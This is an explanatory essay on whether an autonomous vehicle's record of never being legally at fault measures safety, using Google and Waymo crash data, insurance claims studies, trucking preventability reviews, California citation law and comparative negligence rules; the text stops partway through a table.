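# Is Never Being Legally at Fault a Meaningful Safety Metric for AI Systems?

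## What "never at fault" claims and what would test it

Companies that run driverless cars, and writers who follow them, often defend the cars' safety record by pointing out that the cars were not at fault in their crashes. Legal fault is a finding or presumption that a party broke a legal duty of care and is responsible for the harm. A car can contribute to a crash without being legally at fault, so a record free of legal fault does not by itself show whether people are safer with the car on the road than without it. Developers can offer the same defence for any AI system whose accidents also involve human mistakes. Most of the evidence concerns driverless cars because they have the most complete public crash records.

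An automated driving system (ADS) is software and hardware that does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, with no human supervising. Supervised driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and take over when it goes wrong. The difference affects any claim about fault because a supervising human can correct the software's mistakes before they cause crashes, and the crash record then omits them. Supervision is also unreliable. Google told the Senate Commerce Committee that it was developing a car that needs no human intervention because a study had found that people in partly automated cars took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take control. The cars behind Google's early safety claims fell between the two types, because the software did the driving but a test driver sat ready to take the wheel.

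### The claim from 2015 to today

In May 2015 Chris Urmson, the director of Google's self-driving car project, wrote that its cars had had 11 accidents in six years of testing and that "not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident" (DW, *Google's self-drive crash rate*, 2015). Until then Google had kept the details private. Its co-founder Sergey Brin defended that policy at a shareholders' meeting in early June, saying it protected the identities of the people involved (Fortune, 2015). The same week Google (2015) published its first monthly report, which repeated Urmson's claim and counted 12 minor accidents over more than 1.8 million miles. eWeek reported that by July the cars had been in 14 collisions, 11 of them rear-end, and had still caused none.

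In eight of the first 12 accidents Google listed, another vehicle hit the Google car from behind. In three more, another driver veered into it, rolled through a stop sign or brushed a sensor while squeezing past. In the remaining accident, in August 2011, a Google employee on an errand drove into the back of a stopped vehicle. Google could still claim that its software had never been at fault, because the employee was driving manually. But people had driven 796,250 of the 1.8 million miles, so comparing the clean record with the full mileage credited the software with miles it had not driven.

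The record without fault depended on the test drivers as well as the software, because the drivers prevented some crashes. They took manual control 69 times for safety reasons during one reporting period, and Google replayed those events in a simulator to see what would have happened if they hadn't. Fortune (2016) reported that the car would have hit something 13 times and that the software would have been at fault in 10 of those cases. Urmson noted that most of these incidents came early and that only five fell within the 370,000 miles driven in 11 months of 2015.

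The claim ended on 14 February 2016, when a Google Lexus in Mountain View moved left within its lane to get around sandbags and struck the side of a city bus at about 2 mph. BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus* reported that Google accepted "some responsibility", saying there would have been no collision "if our car hadn't moved". The transit authority said its driver was not at fault. A claims adjuster had not yet determined liability, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident*.

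Google's reasoning here was about causation, not duty. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, and the car's movement was plainly a but-for cause of the bus crash. The car's behaviour was also a but-for cause of several of the earlier crashes. In April 2015 a Google car crept forward to turn right on a red light, stopped for an approaching vehicle and was just starting to move again when the driver behind hit it at about 5 mph. That collision would probably not have happened if the car had not stopped partway through the turn, yet Google listed it among the accidents its car did not cause. The but-for test is too broad to settle responsibility alone, and Google applied it to the bus crash but not to the rear-end crashes.

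Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, and the usual word has changed from "cause" to "fault". *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, a September 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that human drivers had hit a Waymo from behind in 17 of Waymo's 25 most serious crashes. A year later, the newsletter's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* attributed 37 of 41 crashes that involved driving mistakes mostly or completely to other drivers. Its latest review, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

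Companies also describe crashes as unavoidable. The self-driving safety researcher Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this ignores how a careful and competent human would have read the situation beforehand. He cites a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car was below the speed limit and braked from 17 to 6 mph, by Waymo's account, but a careful driver might have driven more slowly near a school at drop-off time.

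### Three questions about one crash

On 27 August 2026 an empty Waymo stopped at a Denver intersection that had no stop sign or marked crosswalk. The car behind it stopped too, and the driver of a third car hit that car and pushed it into the back of the Waymo. Nobody was seriously injured. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported that the two drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, while a Waymo spokesperson said it was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting to cross and then did. One of the drivers saw nobody crossing.

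Police cited the third driver for following too closely, which is a breach of legal duty. State law requires vehicles to yield to pedestrians at intersections even without painted lines, so if the pedestrian was there, the Waymo was obeying the law.

Causal contribution is the part a system's behaviour played in producing a harm or making it worse, whether or not the system broke a duty. The third driver's short following distance contributed to the crash. The crash also would not have happened if the Waymo had not stopped, but how much weight the stop deserves depends on how hard the car braked and whether it had a reason to. A police spokesperson saw no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash. The driver directly behind it stopped in time, which suggests that an attentive driver had enough room. Braking data and sensor recordings, which Waymo probably holds, could settle the question.

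One crash cannot show whether people are safer with the system than they would be without it. A human taxi driver who ignored the pedestrian might have avoided the collision in Denver, but the same habit at thousands of other corners might have injured people on foot. The relevant measure is counterfactual harm reduction, which is the harm expected under a stated alternative to the system minus the harm that occurred with it. Estimating it requires data on a whole fleet's crashes and its exposure, meaning the amount of activity, such as miles driven, over which they occurred. IIHS, an insurers' research institute, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes regardless of blame.

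### Who answers which question

In the United States, police, insurers and courts deal mainly with duty and payment. Police decide whether to cite someone for a traffic offence, insurers' adjusters decide what to pay, and a court rules on negligence if the parties cannot agree. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, points out that a case can take years and that a settlement typically involves no admission of blame, so a finding of fault in a serious crash may take a long time or never come.

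The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can investigate defects and require recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it does not regulate or decide liability. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that early in 2026 Waymo faced a federal investigation over the child in Santa Monica and a separate NTSB investigation over its cars' behaviour around school buses in Austin, where school officials had documented 19 illegal passes. A tally of at-fault crashes leaves out illegal passes that don't end in a crash.

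Most of what the public knows about individual automated-vehicle crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), which requires companies to report them. The companies write the descriptions themselves. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical one from September 2026, in which the Waymo was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when a car made contact with it from behind. The description doesn't use the word "fault", but the order of events leaves little doubt that the other driver was to blame.

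This kind of framing can affect later analysis. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code the companies' SGO descriptions by crash type and striking vehicle, instructing it to consider only the points of contact. In 26 crashes, the report's separate data fields showed the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such from the description in only 7.

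### What a fault metric leaves out

Let H be the total harm rate, for example injury crashes per million miles. It has three parts:

H = I + c(1 − a) + P

I is the rate of crashes that the system initiates. The initiator is the party whose action starts a traffic conflict, and the responder is the party that must react to it. Other parties start conflicts at the rate c, and the system avoids a crash in a share a of them, so c(1 − a) is the rate at which other people's mistakes still end in a crash. P is the rate of provoked crashes, which the system's lawful but unusual behaviour makes more likely and for which another party is normally blamed. Crashes that would not have happened if the system had driven in the ordinary way are counted only in P, so that no crash is counted twice.

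A metric that counts only at-fault crashes mainly measures I. It may also include a little of the rest, for instance when a court finds that a car reacted carelessly to someone else's mistake. The rates below are invented and are given in crashes per million miles.

| Driver | I | c | a | P | H | At-fault crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| System that avoids more conflicts | 0 | 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
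| System that brakes oddly | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| System that reacts poorly | 0 | 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All three systems have a perfect fault record, but one crashes a quarter as often as human drivers and the other two crash twice as often as humans. The system that brakes oddly is a numerical version of Koopman's thought experiment about a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect. Drivers keep running into it, so it crashes twice as often as a human without ever being to blame.

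The human row also shows why a low I is worth having. When two human drivers collide, one usually initiates the crash and the other responds, so across all drivers the two roles are about equally common. A system that never initiated a crash and was otherwise as good as a human would halve its two-car crashes. The evidence on rear-end crashes points towards a low I. In the more serious ones, human-driven cars strike other vehicles as often as they are struck, while Jang found that driverless cars were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle. Abrupt braking could distort that ratio, because it makes a system more likely to be struck but no less likely to strike. Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary at impact, but a car that had just braked hard to a halt would also be stationary.

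Developers sometimes count only at-fault collisions in their tests. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a simulation benchmark for driving software, does this, following an earlier benchmark, nuPlan. The tested car is not at fault if it is stationary at contact or if another vehicle drives into it from behind. It is at fault if it drives into something ahead or makes any contact with a vulnerable road user. A car that stopped for no reason in moving traffic would therefore lose nothing on this score when other cars ran into it.

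Sorting real crashes into the three terms takes judgement. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway it was not qualified to use, and the car stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. An SUV then tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo. The crash looks provoked, but Understanding AI noted that drivers are not supposed to stop on a freeway, so there is a good case for putting it under I. The same review found that Waymo's mistakes were almost always due to excessive caution, which is the kind of mistake most likely to end with somebody else at fault.

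### The dispute over counting blame

People who favour a fault metric think it unfair to hold a company responsible for crashes that others caused, particularly while robotaxis are few and nearly every crash involves a human. This argument is reasonable when deciding who should pay for a crash, but weaker when comparing safety, because the benchmark (the human crash rate, adjusted for place and type of road) also includes crashes in which someone ran into a blameless driver. Excluding such crashes only for robotaxis would bias the comparison in their favour.

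They also argue that there might be far fewer crashes if every car were a robotaxi and none were ever at fault. The formula partly supports this. In such a fleet, the conflicts each car faces from other cars would come from those cars' I, so c would fall as I fell. But pedestrians, cyclists and animals would still start conflicts, and P would remain. Koopman warns that P could even grow if machine learning makes cars better at avoiding blame without reducing harm.

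Koopman objects to filtering crashes by blame mainly because a company that leaves blameless crashes out of its headline figure has less reason to spend money on avoiding them. He would report a fault metric only alongside a count of all harm. He allows that a particular company may still work on avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes, but he does not expect the same of every competitor that is struggling to catch up.

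## Finding out who decided the question of fault

A company can call its car blameless because of a police officer's decision, an insurer's payment, a verdict, a settlement, its own description of the crash or an outsider's reading of that description. The people who make these judgements have different evidence and interests, and some crashes are never judged. A fault count is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these sources it came from.

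| Source | Evidence | Who decides | Usual time | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police citation | The scene, witnesses, sometimes video | An officer | Hours to days | Misses violations that no officer sees or has the power to cite |
| Insurer's payment | Statements, photographs, the police report | A claims adjuster | Weeks to years | Misses harm for which nobody claims; includes some payments made to avoid a dispute |
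| Settlement | Whatever each side shows the other | The parties | Months to years | Leaves fault open |
| Verdict | Testimony and records from both sides | A judge or jury | Years, with appeals | Misses cases that settle, stay pending or never start |
| Company narrative | Sensor data and video, mostly unpublished | The company | Days to weeks | Leans towards blaming others |
| Outside coding | Company narratives or police reports | A researcher, journalist or official | Months | Repeats the gaps and slant of the documents |

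### Police citations and the gap in California

An officer who cites a driver alleges that the driver broke a traffic rule, and need not consider anyone else's conduct. In the Denver crash that Westword reported, following too closely was an offence whether or not the Waymo two cars ahead had a reason to stop, so the citation does not help decide whether the stop was reasonable. The same is true of many rear-end crashes, which make up more than half of the serious crashes involving Waymo's cars.

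A car can also have a clean record because the police had nobody to cite. Until July 2026, police in California could write a ticket for a moving violation, such as running a red light, only if the car had a driver. San Francisco's police chief, Bill Scott, told officers in an internal memo obtained by NBC Bay Area that they could not issue one to a car in driverless mode. When police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo on 27 September 2025, they had to contact the company instead of writing a ticket, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. Driverless cars did get parking tickets. Texas made the owner of a driverless car its legal operator in 2017, and Arizona also let police cite the owner. The same software could therefore run a red light and get a ticket in Austin but not in San Francisco.

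The gap also biased crash records. If a human driver and a driverless car collided in California and both had broken a rule, police could cite only the human. Driverless cars received no moving-violation tickets there before July 2026 because the law did not allow them, so an evaluator cannot use the absence of tickets to judge how well the cars drove.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024, created a substitute for the traffic ticket. The section it added to the California Vehicle Code (2024) took effect on 1 January 2025 but could not operate until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued regulations. The DMV announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the new process began on 1 July.

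An officer who sees an alleged violation can now send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which records the violation, its time and place, and the car's licence plate. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car's driving put people at risk of injury and marked the notice for priority review. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

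The DMV's announcement described this as letting police cite companies for moving violations, but a notice carries less weight than a ticket. Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. Piedmont Exedra noted that the bill sets no specific penalty. The DMV investigates instead, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that it can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem.

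The notices give evaluators a new source of information about illegal driving that does not end in a crash. But an officer has to see the violation, so a low count may only mean that few officers were watching. Any rise in recorded violations after July 2026 will also be hard to interpret, because California had no comparable count before.

### Claims, settlements and verdicts

When someone claims compensation for a crash, an insurance adjuster decides whether the insurer's customer is liable and how much to pay. Koopman thinks insurers may assign blame fairly consistently when two vehicles collide. Each driver normally has an insurer with a reason to contest the other side's account. An injured pedestrian or cyclist may have no relevant insurance, and so may have nobody to argue that the robotaxi was to blame. If the injuries are moderate, the likely payment may be too small to interest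 a lawyer. Koopman adds that companies may draw some victims into arbitration, which keeps the dispute out of court. A count of at-fault crashes based on payments is therefore likely to be too low for crashes that injure people outside cars.

Payments can also overstate fault. An insurer may pay a small claim because fighting it would cost more. The rules for dividing fault by percentage vary between states, so the same collision could lead to a payment in one state and none in another.

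Settlements are harder to interpret, because without an admission an outsider cannot tell whether a company paid to save legal costs or because it expected to lose. Understanding AI describes two disputes about "dooring", in which a passenger opens a door into the path of a cyclist. Uber settled one in 2023 for an undisclosed sum, which was probably more than $1 million, according to the newsletter. A payment of that size suggests a serious claim, but the settlement does not count as a finding of fault. In the other dispute, a cyclist sued Waymo in June 2025 over a crash that February. The cyclist said that the car was illegally parked and that its passengers heard no warning, which Waymo denied. While a case like this is open, a company can truthfully say that nobody has found it at fault.

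A trial tests the evidence most thoroughly, because each side can demand records from the other and challenge them. Few crashes go to trial, and a lawsuit may not begin until months or years after the crash.

The delay is a bigger problem when a fleet is growing fast. Waymo had driven 96 million miles by the end of June 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). More than half of those miles were then at most eight months old. If a contested case takes two years, crashes on those miles could not yet have produced verdicts, and a count of adverse verdicts per mile would have been too low by at least half. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by listing unresolved crashes separately instead of counting them as blameless.

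### Company narratives

Robotaxi companies have the best evidence about their own crashes and the strongest interest in how other people see those crashes. Koopman suspects that lawyers, rather than engineers, shape many of the descriptions that companies file. He cites a company that blamed an "improperly" positioned towed vehicle after two of its robotaxis hit the vehicle on the same trip. The company later issued a recall to fix the problem, which implies a safety defect. In another crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding oncoming car, and one person in each vehicle was injured. The company's report described the other driver as "at most fault". Even if that was right, the turn was a mistake that endangered the robotaxi's passenger.

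Omissions from a company's account of a crash can matter more than its wording. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet. NBC Bay Area reported that, according to the DMV, Cruise at first showed state investigators video only up to the initial stop. Cruise denied withholding anything, but it later had to pay $112,500 in penalties for withholding information from regulators. Someone who saw only the shorter video could reasonably have put nearly all the blame on the hit-and-run driver, because it left out the dragging, the injury for which the software was most clearly responsible.

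Using the companies' crash descriptions, Jang's language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the separate data fields showed the ADS vehicle striking, which suggests that the companies' wording matters. Relying on the descriptions would have lowered the ADS vehicles' share of striking roles from 10.7% to 4.1%, so Jang used the contact fields for the main analysis.

The 19 crashes that the model missed can't all be counted as hidden cases of fault, because a car can strike another with its front end when the other car cuts in. The model may also have made mistakes, though Jang attributes the misses to the companies' framing. It identified the striking vehicle correctly in 87% of the crashes that Jang could check, but ADS vehicles are so rarely the striking vehicle that a model could score well by nearly always choosing the other one. Having neutral observers describe the same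 crashes would show how much of the effect came from the wording and how much from the model.

The omissions are easier to establish. In 512 crashes the company named a police agency in the data fields, but at least 237 of the descriptions did not mention the police. At least 20 of 112 descriptions left out an airbag that had gone off, and at least 18 of 241 left out an injury. The companies did not conceal these facts, since they disclosed them elsewhere on the same form. But anyone who reads only the descriptions will think some crashes were milder than they were.

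### Coding crashes from the outside

An outsider can read the reports and judge fault independently. Understanding AI did this for the 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Of the 41 crashes that involved a driving mistake, it blamed 37 mostly or completely on others. The table shows how it arrived at that number.

| What happened | Crashes | How the newsletter judged it |
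|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, 19 times from behind | 24 | Others mostly or completely at fault |
| Another vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind | 7 | Others mostly or completely at fault |
| Another car entered the Waymo's right of way | 4 | Others mostly or completely at fault |
| A bicycle or car hit a Waymo in an intersection | 2 | Others mostly or completely at fault |
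| Another vehicle sideswiped a Waymo while passing | 3 | Others partly at fault; Waymo might have done better |
| A Waymo braked for a cat and several cars hit it and each other from behind | 1 | Unclear |
| A passenger's door hit a bicycle or scooter | 3 | No driving mistake |
| A front wheel came off | 1 | Mechanical failure |

Many of these judgements would be hard to dispute. In one crash, a pickup truck came loose from the vehicle towing it, rolled backwards and hit a Waymo waiting at a traffic light. Other vehicles hit seven moving Waymos from behind, and five of those Waymos were approaching an intersection at less than 3 mph. Even if several judgements were reversed, other people would still be responsible for most of the crashes.

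The less certain cases depend heavily on Waymo's account. According to the newsletter, the report does not make clear whether the Waymo should have detected the cat sooner and braked more gently. One of the sideswiped cars was trying to merge and had stopped partly between two lanes because of a stopped car ahead. How bad that decision was depends on the surrounding traffic, which a short description cannot convey. Waymo also classified the severity of the injuries.

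The result also depends on what counts as driving. The newsletter put the three dooring crashes outside Waymo's driving record, although two of them were among the seven crashes with significant injuries. Choosing where to let passengers out is part of a taxi driver's job, and the cyclist's lawsuit alleges that Waymo's car stopped in an illegal place to do so. If the dooring crashes counted as driving mistakes by Waymo, the share of crashes mostly or completely due to others would fall from 37 of 41 (90%) to 37 of 44 (84%).

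Shortly after the period covered, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo from behind, was then hit by another car and died. The newsletter left the crash out because Waymo's report to NHTSA was not yet available. Brad Templeton, a columnist and former adviser to Waymo, had already written that the company was "apparently not at fault". Anyone counting fatal crashes by fault would be relying on a former adviser's first impression, though he may well have been right.

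Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) also coded the companies' descriptions by hand in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study behind the crash-rate comparison. They judged that automated vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Their agreement with the newsletter shows that careful readers draw similar conclusions from these reports, but it doesn't independently confirm what happened, because both relied on the companies' accounts. The researchers also warn that hand coding is unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

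Police reports avoid the company's wording but can be incomplete. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, collected 10,892 of them for its *Crash Weighting Analysis* (2015), nearly all from fatal crashes. Reviewers looked for the "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. For 36% of the trucks and buses, they assigned it to the vehicle or its driver, and for 61%, to someone or something else. For most of the rest, the report did not contain enough information to assign it.

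FMCSA then compared some of these judgements with a federal survey of crash causes that used the same method, and the two agreed on 249 of 277 vehicles. But the police reports were weakest on the information that matters most for fault. When FMCSA checked them against the federal database of fatal crashes, 82% were missing information about what the drivers had done to contribute, while weather matched in 96%.

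Missing evidence can change a finding. In 767 crashes, an inspection afterwards found that the truck or its driver should not have been on the road, for instance because of a mechanical defect. FMCSA expected reviewers to hold the trucking company responsible in these cases, but they did so in only 43%, probably because they had not seen the inspection results. FMCSA's expectation is open to question, since a truck with a faulty light might be breaking the law but have done nothing to cause a crash in which a drunk driver hits it.

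### What liability claims show about Waymo

Insurance claims are the strongest evidence in favour of fault data. The injured party starts the claim, not the robotaxi company, and insurers hold comparable records for huge numbers of human drivers. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has twice worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims in the first study, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. There were 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers.

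Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) covers 25.3 million miles and adds Los Angeles and Austin. Its human baseline draws on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. It also separately compares Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
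|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

Two injury claims are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If claims arise independently and the expected figures are exact, the 95% range for the reduction is about 72% to 99% for injuries and 78% to 95% for property damage. Even the low end of each range is a large improvement. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results. People can also file claims long after a crash, so the count for the most recent miles could have grown.

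The human baseline is large but inexact. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the first study estimated insured drivers' annual mileage. If people drove more than the estimate, their true claim rate was lower and Waymo's advantage smaller. Insurers also tend to classify private cars by where their owners live, though the owners drive elsewhere too. These problems could change the percentages but probably not the direction of the result. In the first study, people would have had to drive more than four times the estimated mileage to remove the difference in property damage claims.

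Waymo uses liability claims as "a proxy for at-fault collisions", and they work fairly well for that purpose. The study applies the same filter to humans and robotaxis, unlike a bare count of Waymo's at-fault crashes. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars initiate far fewer crashes than human drivers do. Waymo goes further and says the study shows it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. That conclusion requires assuming that Waymo had no responsibility whenever nobody made a claim, but some people with good grounds for a claim never make one.

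Claims against Waymo also leave out most of the harm from any crashes its cars provoke. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the car behind hits it, the claim normally goes to the other driver's insurer. A system that brakes oddly could therefore look excellent in a liability study even as injuries around it rose. Waymo's separate figures for all crashes make this unlikely in its case, but a liability study alone could not rule it out for another company.

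Counting only liability claims leaves out many crashes. In a paper on insurance pricing, Jang counts 648 reported Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in the same four cities, or 5.6 per million miles. The Swiss Re study's 11 claims come to 0.4 per million miles. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests about 13 reported crashes for every liability claim. Many of the crashes that led to no claim were probably trivial or clearly someone else's fault.

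No larger claims study appears to have followed. Jang still relied on the 25.3-million-mile results in 2026, when they covered only about an eighth of Waymo's total mileage. Jang also notes that each software release can change the risk abruptly, so claims against an older version may not reflect the risk of the current one. Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, wanted credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs. NAMIC says insurers cannot price automated miles differently from human ones until they have these figures.

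### Whether fault predicts future crashes

An incomplete fault record could still be useful if it predicted future crashes better than a count of all crashes. FMCSA has tested this on trucking companies. It ranks them partly by a Crash Indicator, which counts their crashes regardless of who caused them, and uses the ranking to decide where to intervene. Many in the industry consider this unfair, but companies above the indicator's threshold went on to have a crash rate 85% higher than the national average. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes involvement in crashes, whatever the company's role, as a strong indicator of future risk.

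For the 2015 study, FMCSA ranked companies on their crashes from 2009 and 2010 and tracked the highest-ranked ones from January 2011 to June 2012. It then did the same with two rankings that accounted for fault. One gave more weight to crashes attributed to the trucking company and less to those attributed to others. The other dropped crashes that reviewers had not attributed to the company. If fault added useful information, the companies at the top of the new rankings should have had higher crash rates than those at the top of the old one.

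When FMCSA used all crashes, the later crash rate of the top-ranked companies barely changed (−1.3% to +0.7%). When it used only fatal crashes, the rate rose by 1.8% to 5.0%, so including fault helped a little.

The result for all crashes is weaker evidence against using fault than it seems. Reviewers had read police reports only for fatal crashes, and FMCSA attributed some single-vehicle crashes to the company automatically. More than 80% of the crashes in the test had no finding. Dropping the 3,613 crashes in which reviewers had cleared the company removed less than 3% of the more than 125,000 total, so it could hardly have changed the rankings. The test on fatal crashes was fairer, because more than three-quarters of them had a finding. But it covered only about 4,500 crashes, and errors in the police reports may have hidden some of the benefit of considering fault.

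Knowing who was at fault may improve predictions slightly, but a simple count of crashes already predicts a good deal. Blameless crashes may carry information because some companies drive on busier roads or at more dangerous hours, or because their drivers react poorly to other people's mistakes. FMCSA's test cannot separate these explanations. FMCSA also compared many trucking companies, whereas there are only a few robotaxi fleets and their software keeps changing.

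FMCSA nevertheless began letting companies have blameless crashes removed from the ranking, and FMCSA (2023) gives industry concerns as the reason. A trial that began in 2017 covered eight types of crash. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that FMCSA reviewed more than 5,600 crashes in the trial and found 94% not preventable by the driver or company. Under the permanent programme, set out in *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (FMCSA, 2020), FMCSA leaves crashes it finds not preventable out of the calculation it uses to set its priorities. By 2023 the programme covered 16 types of crash.

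By 26 June 2026 the programme had made 74,513 determinations, according to FMCSA (2026). It found 71,446 crashes (96%) not preventable and 1,245 (under 2%) preventable, and left 1,822 undecided. The 96% does not show how often truckers are blameless in general, because only certain types of crash qualify, companies choose which ones to submit, and they have little reason to submit those they expect to lose. Companies with more than 500 vehicles won 97% of their cases, compared with 92% for those with five or fewer, perhaps because large companies are better at choosing and documenting them. A robotaxi company that chose which crashes an outside panel reviewed could report a similarly high percentage even if its cars drove badly.

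Reviewing every serious crash would avoid that problem, and reading the reports would not be expensive. In the 2015 study, each police report took 19 minutes and cost $26.50, including a quality check. At that rate, reviewing the 2,450 ADS crashes in Jang's collection would take about 780 hours and cost about $65,000 in 2015 prices. That may be a lot for a small research team but is little for a regulator. Obtaining the evidence and hearing appeals take longer. The president of OOIDA, a truckers' association, complained that companies wait more than 90 days for a preventability decision, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA denies requests to alter accident reporting procedures*. FMCSA warned in 2015 that a full process with appeals could take more than two years, by which time the crash would no longer count in the ranking.

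## How negligence law divides fault for the same crash

States have different rules for turning shared fault into payment, so a robotaxi company may owe damages in one state and nothing in another, even if juries in both agree on the facts of the crash and how badly each driver behaved. A count of crashes for which a company was "liable" therefore partly reflects where it operates. Negligence law also sets only a minimum standard of care, so a company that meets it does not have to pay for the harm its cars still contribute to.

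### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a robotaxi turns left in front of a speeding oncoming car and the two collide. The other driver sues the robotaxi company for negligence and must prove five elements.

| Element | What it requires | In this crash |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care | Anyone who puts a car on the road owes this to other road users |
| Breach | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have | The robotaxi turned when the oncoming car was too close |
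| Cause in fact | The harm would not have happened without the breach | If the robotaxi had waited, the cars would not have met |
| Proximate cause | The harm was a foreseeable enough result of the breach for the law to attach responsibility | Hitting an oncoming car is the main danger of turning too early |
| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates | Injuries and a wrecked car |

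A negligence claim fails if any element is missing, so a company can escape liability even when its car drove badly. When a car illegally passes a school bus, as Waymo's did in Austin, nobody can claim damages unless someone is hurt. In the San Francisco freeway crash, an SUV steered around a stopped Waymo and hit a pickup truck. Waymo could concede that stopping there was careless and still argue that the SUV driver's choice was the proximate cause. If a jury finds for the defendant without giving reasons, outsiders usually cannot tell which element failed.

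Breach is the hardest element of negligence to apply to software. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill", a standard written for humans. A court could compare the car's driving with a careful human's or examine how carefully the company designed and tested the car. The results may differ because a company can test thoroughly and still release a car that makes a turn no careful person would make. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas from the company Mobileye, is one attempt to define reasonable driving in advance.

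### From all or nothing to percentages

In the example the other driver was speeding, so the company will argue that the driver was negligent too. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, that argument could defeat the claim, because a claimant whose own carelessness contributed to the harm at all normally recovered nothing.

The case that ended this rule in California began in November 1968, when Nga Li turned left across three lanes of a Los Angeles street towards a service station and a Yellow Cab hit the back of her car. The trial judge found that the taxi driver had been going about 30 mph, which was unsafe there, and had entered the intersection on a yellow light. But Li had turned when the taxi was dangerously close, so she got no damages. A count of the crashes Yellow Cab was liable for would have left this one out, although its driver had been driving unsafely.

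In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), the Supreme Court of California replaced the old rule with comparative negligence, which divides fault for one harm among the parties by percentage and adjusts damages to match. The court reasoned that if liability depends on fault, the extent of fault should determine the extent of liability. It added that juries were already evading the old rule by quietly reducing a careless claimant's damages instead of denying them, which produced haphazard results. By then, 25 states had adopted some form of comparative negligence by statute, and Florida's courts had done so in 1973.

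California chose the "pure" form, which lets a claimant who was mostly at fault still recover the defendant's share of the loss. Many other states use a modified form that bars claimants who bear too much of the fault. Under a 50% bar, claimants recover only if their share is below 50%. Under a 51% bar, a claimant with exactly 50% of the fault still recovers half the loss, but anyone with more gets nothing. A few states never gave up contributory negligence, and Maryland's highest court declined to abandon it as recently as 2013.

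### One crash under four rules

Suppose the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the robotaxi and 70% to the speeding driver, who lost $100,000. The table shows how much the driver would recover from the company under that split and under an equal one.

| Rule | Robotaxi 30%, driver 70% | Robotaxi 50%, driver 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $30,000 | $50,000 |
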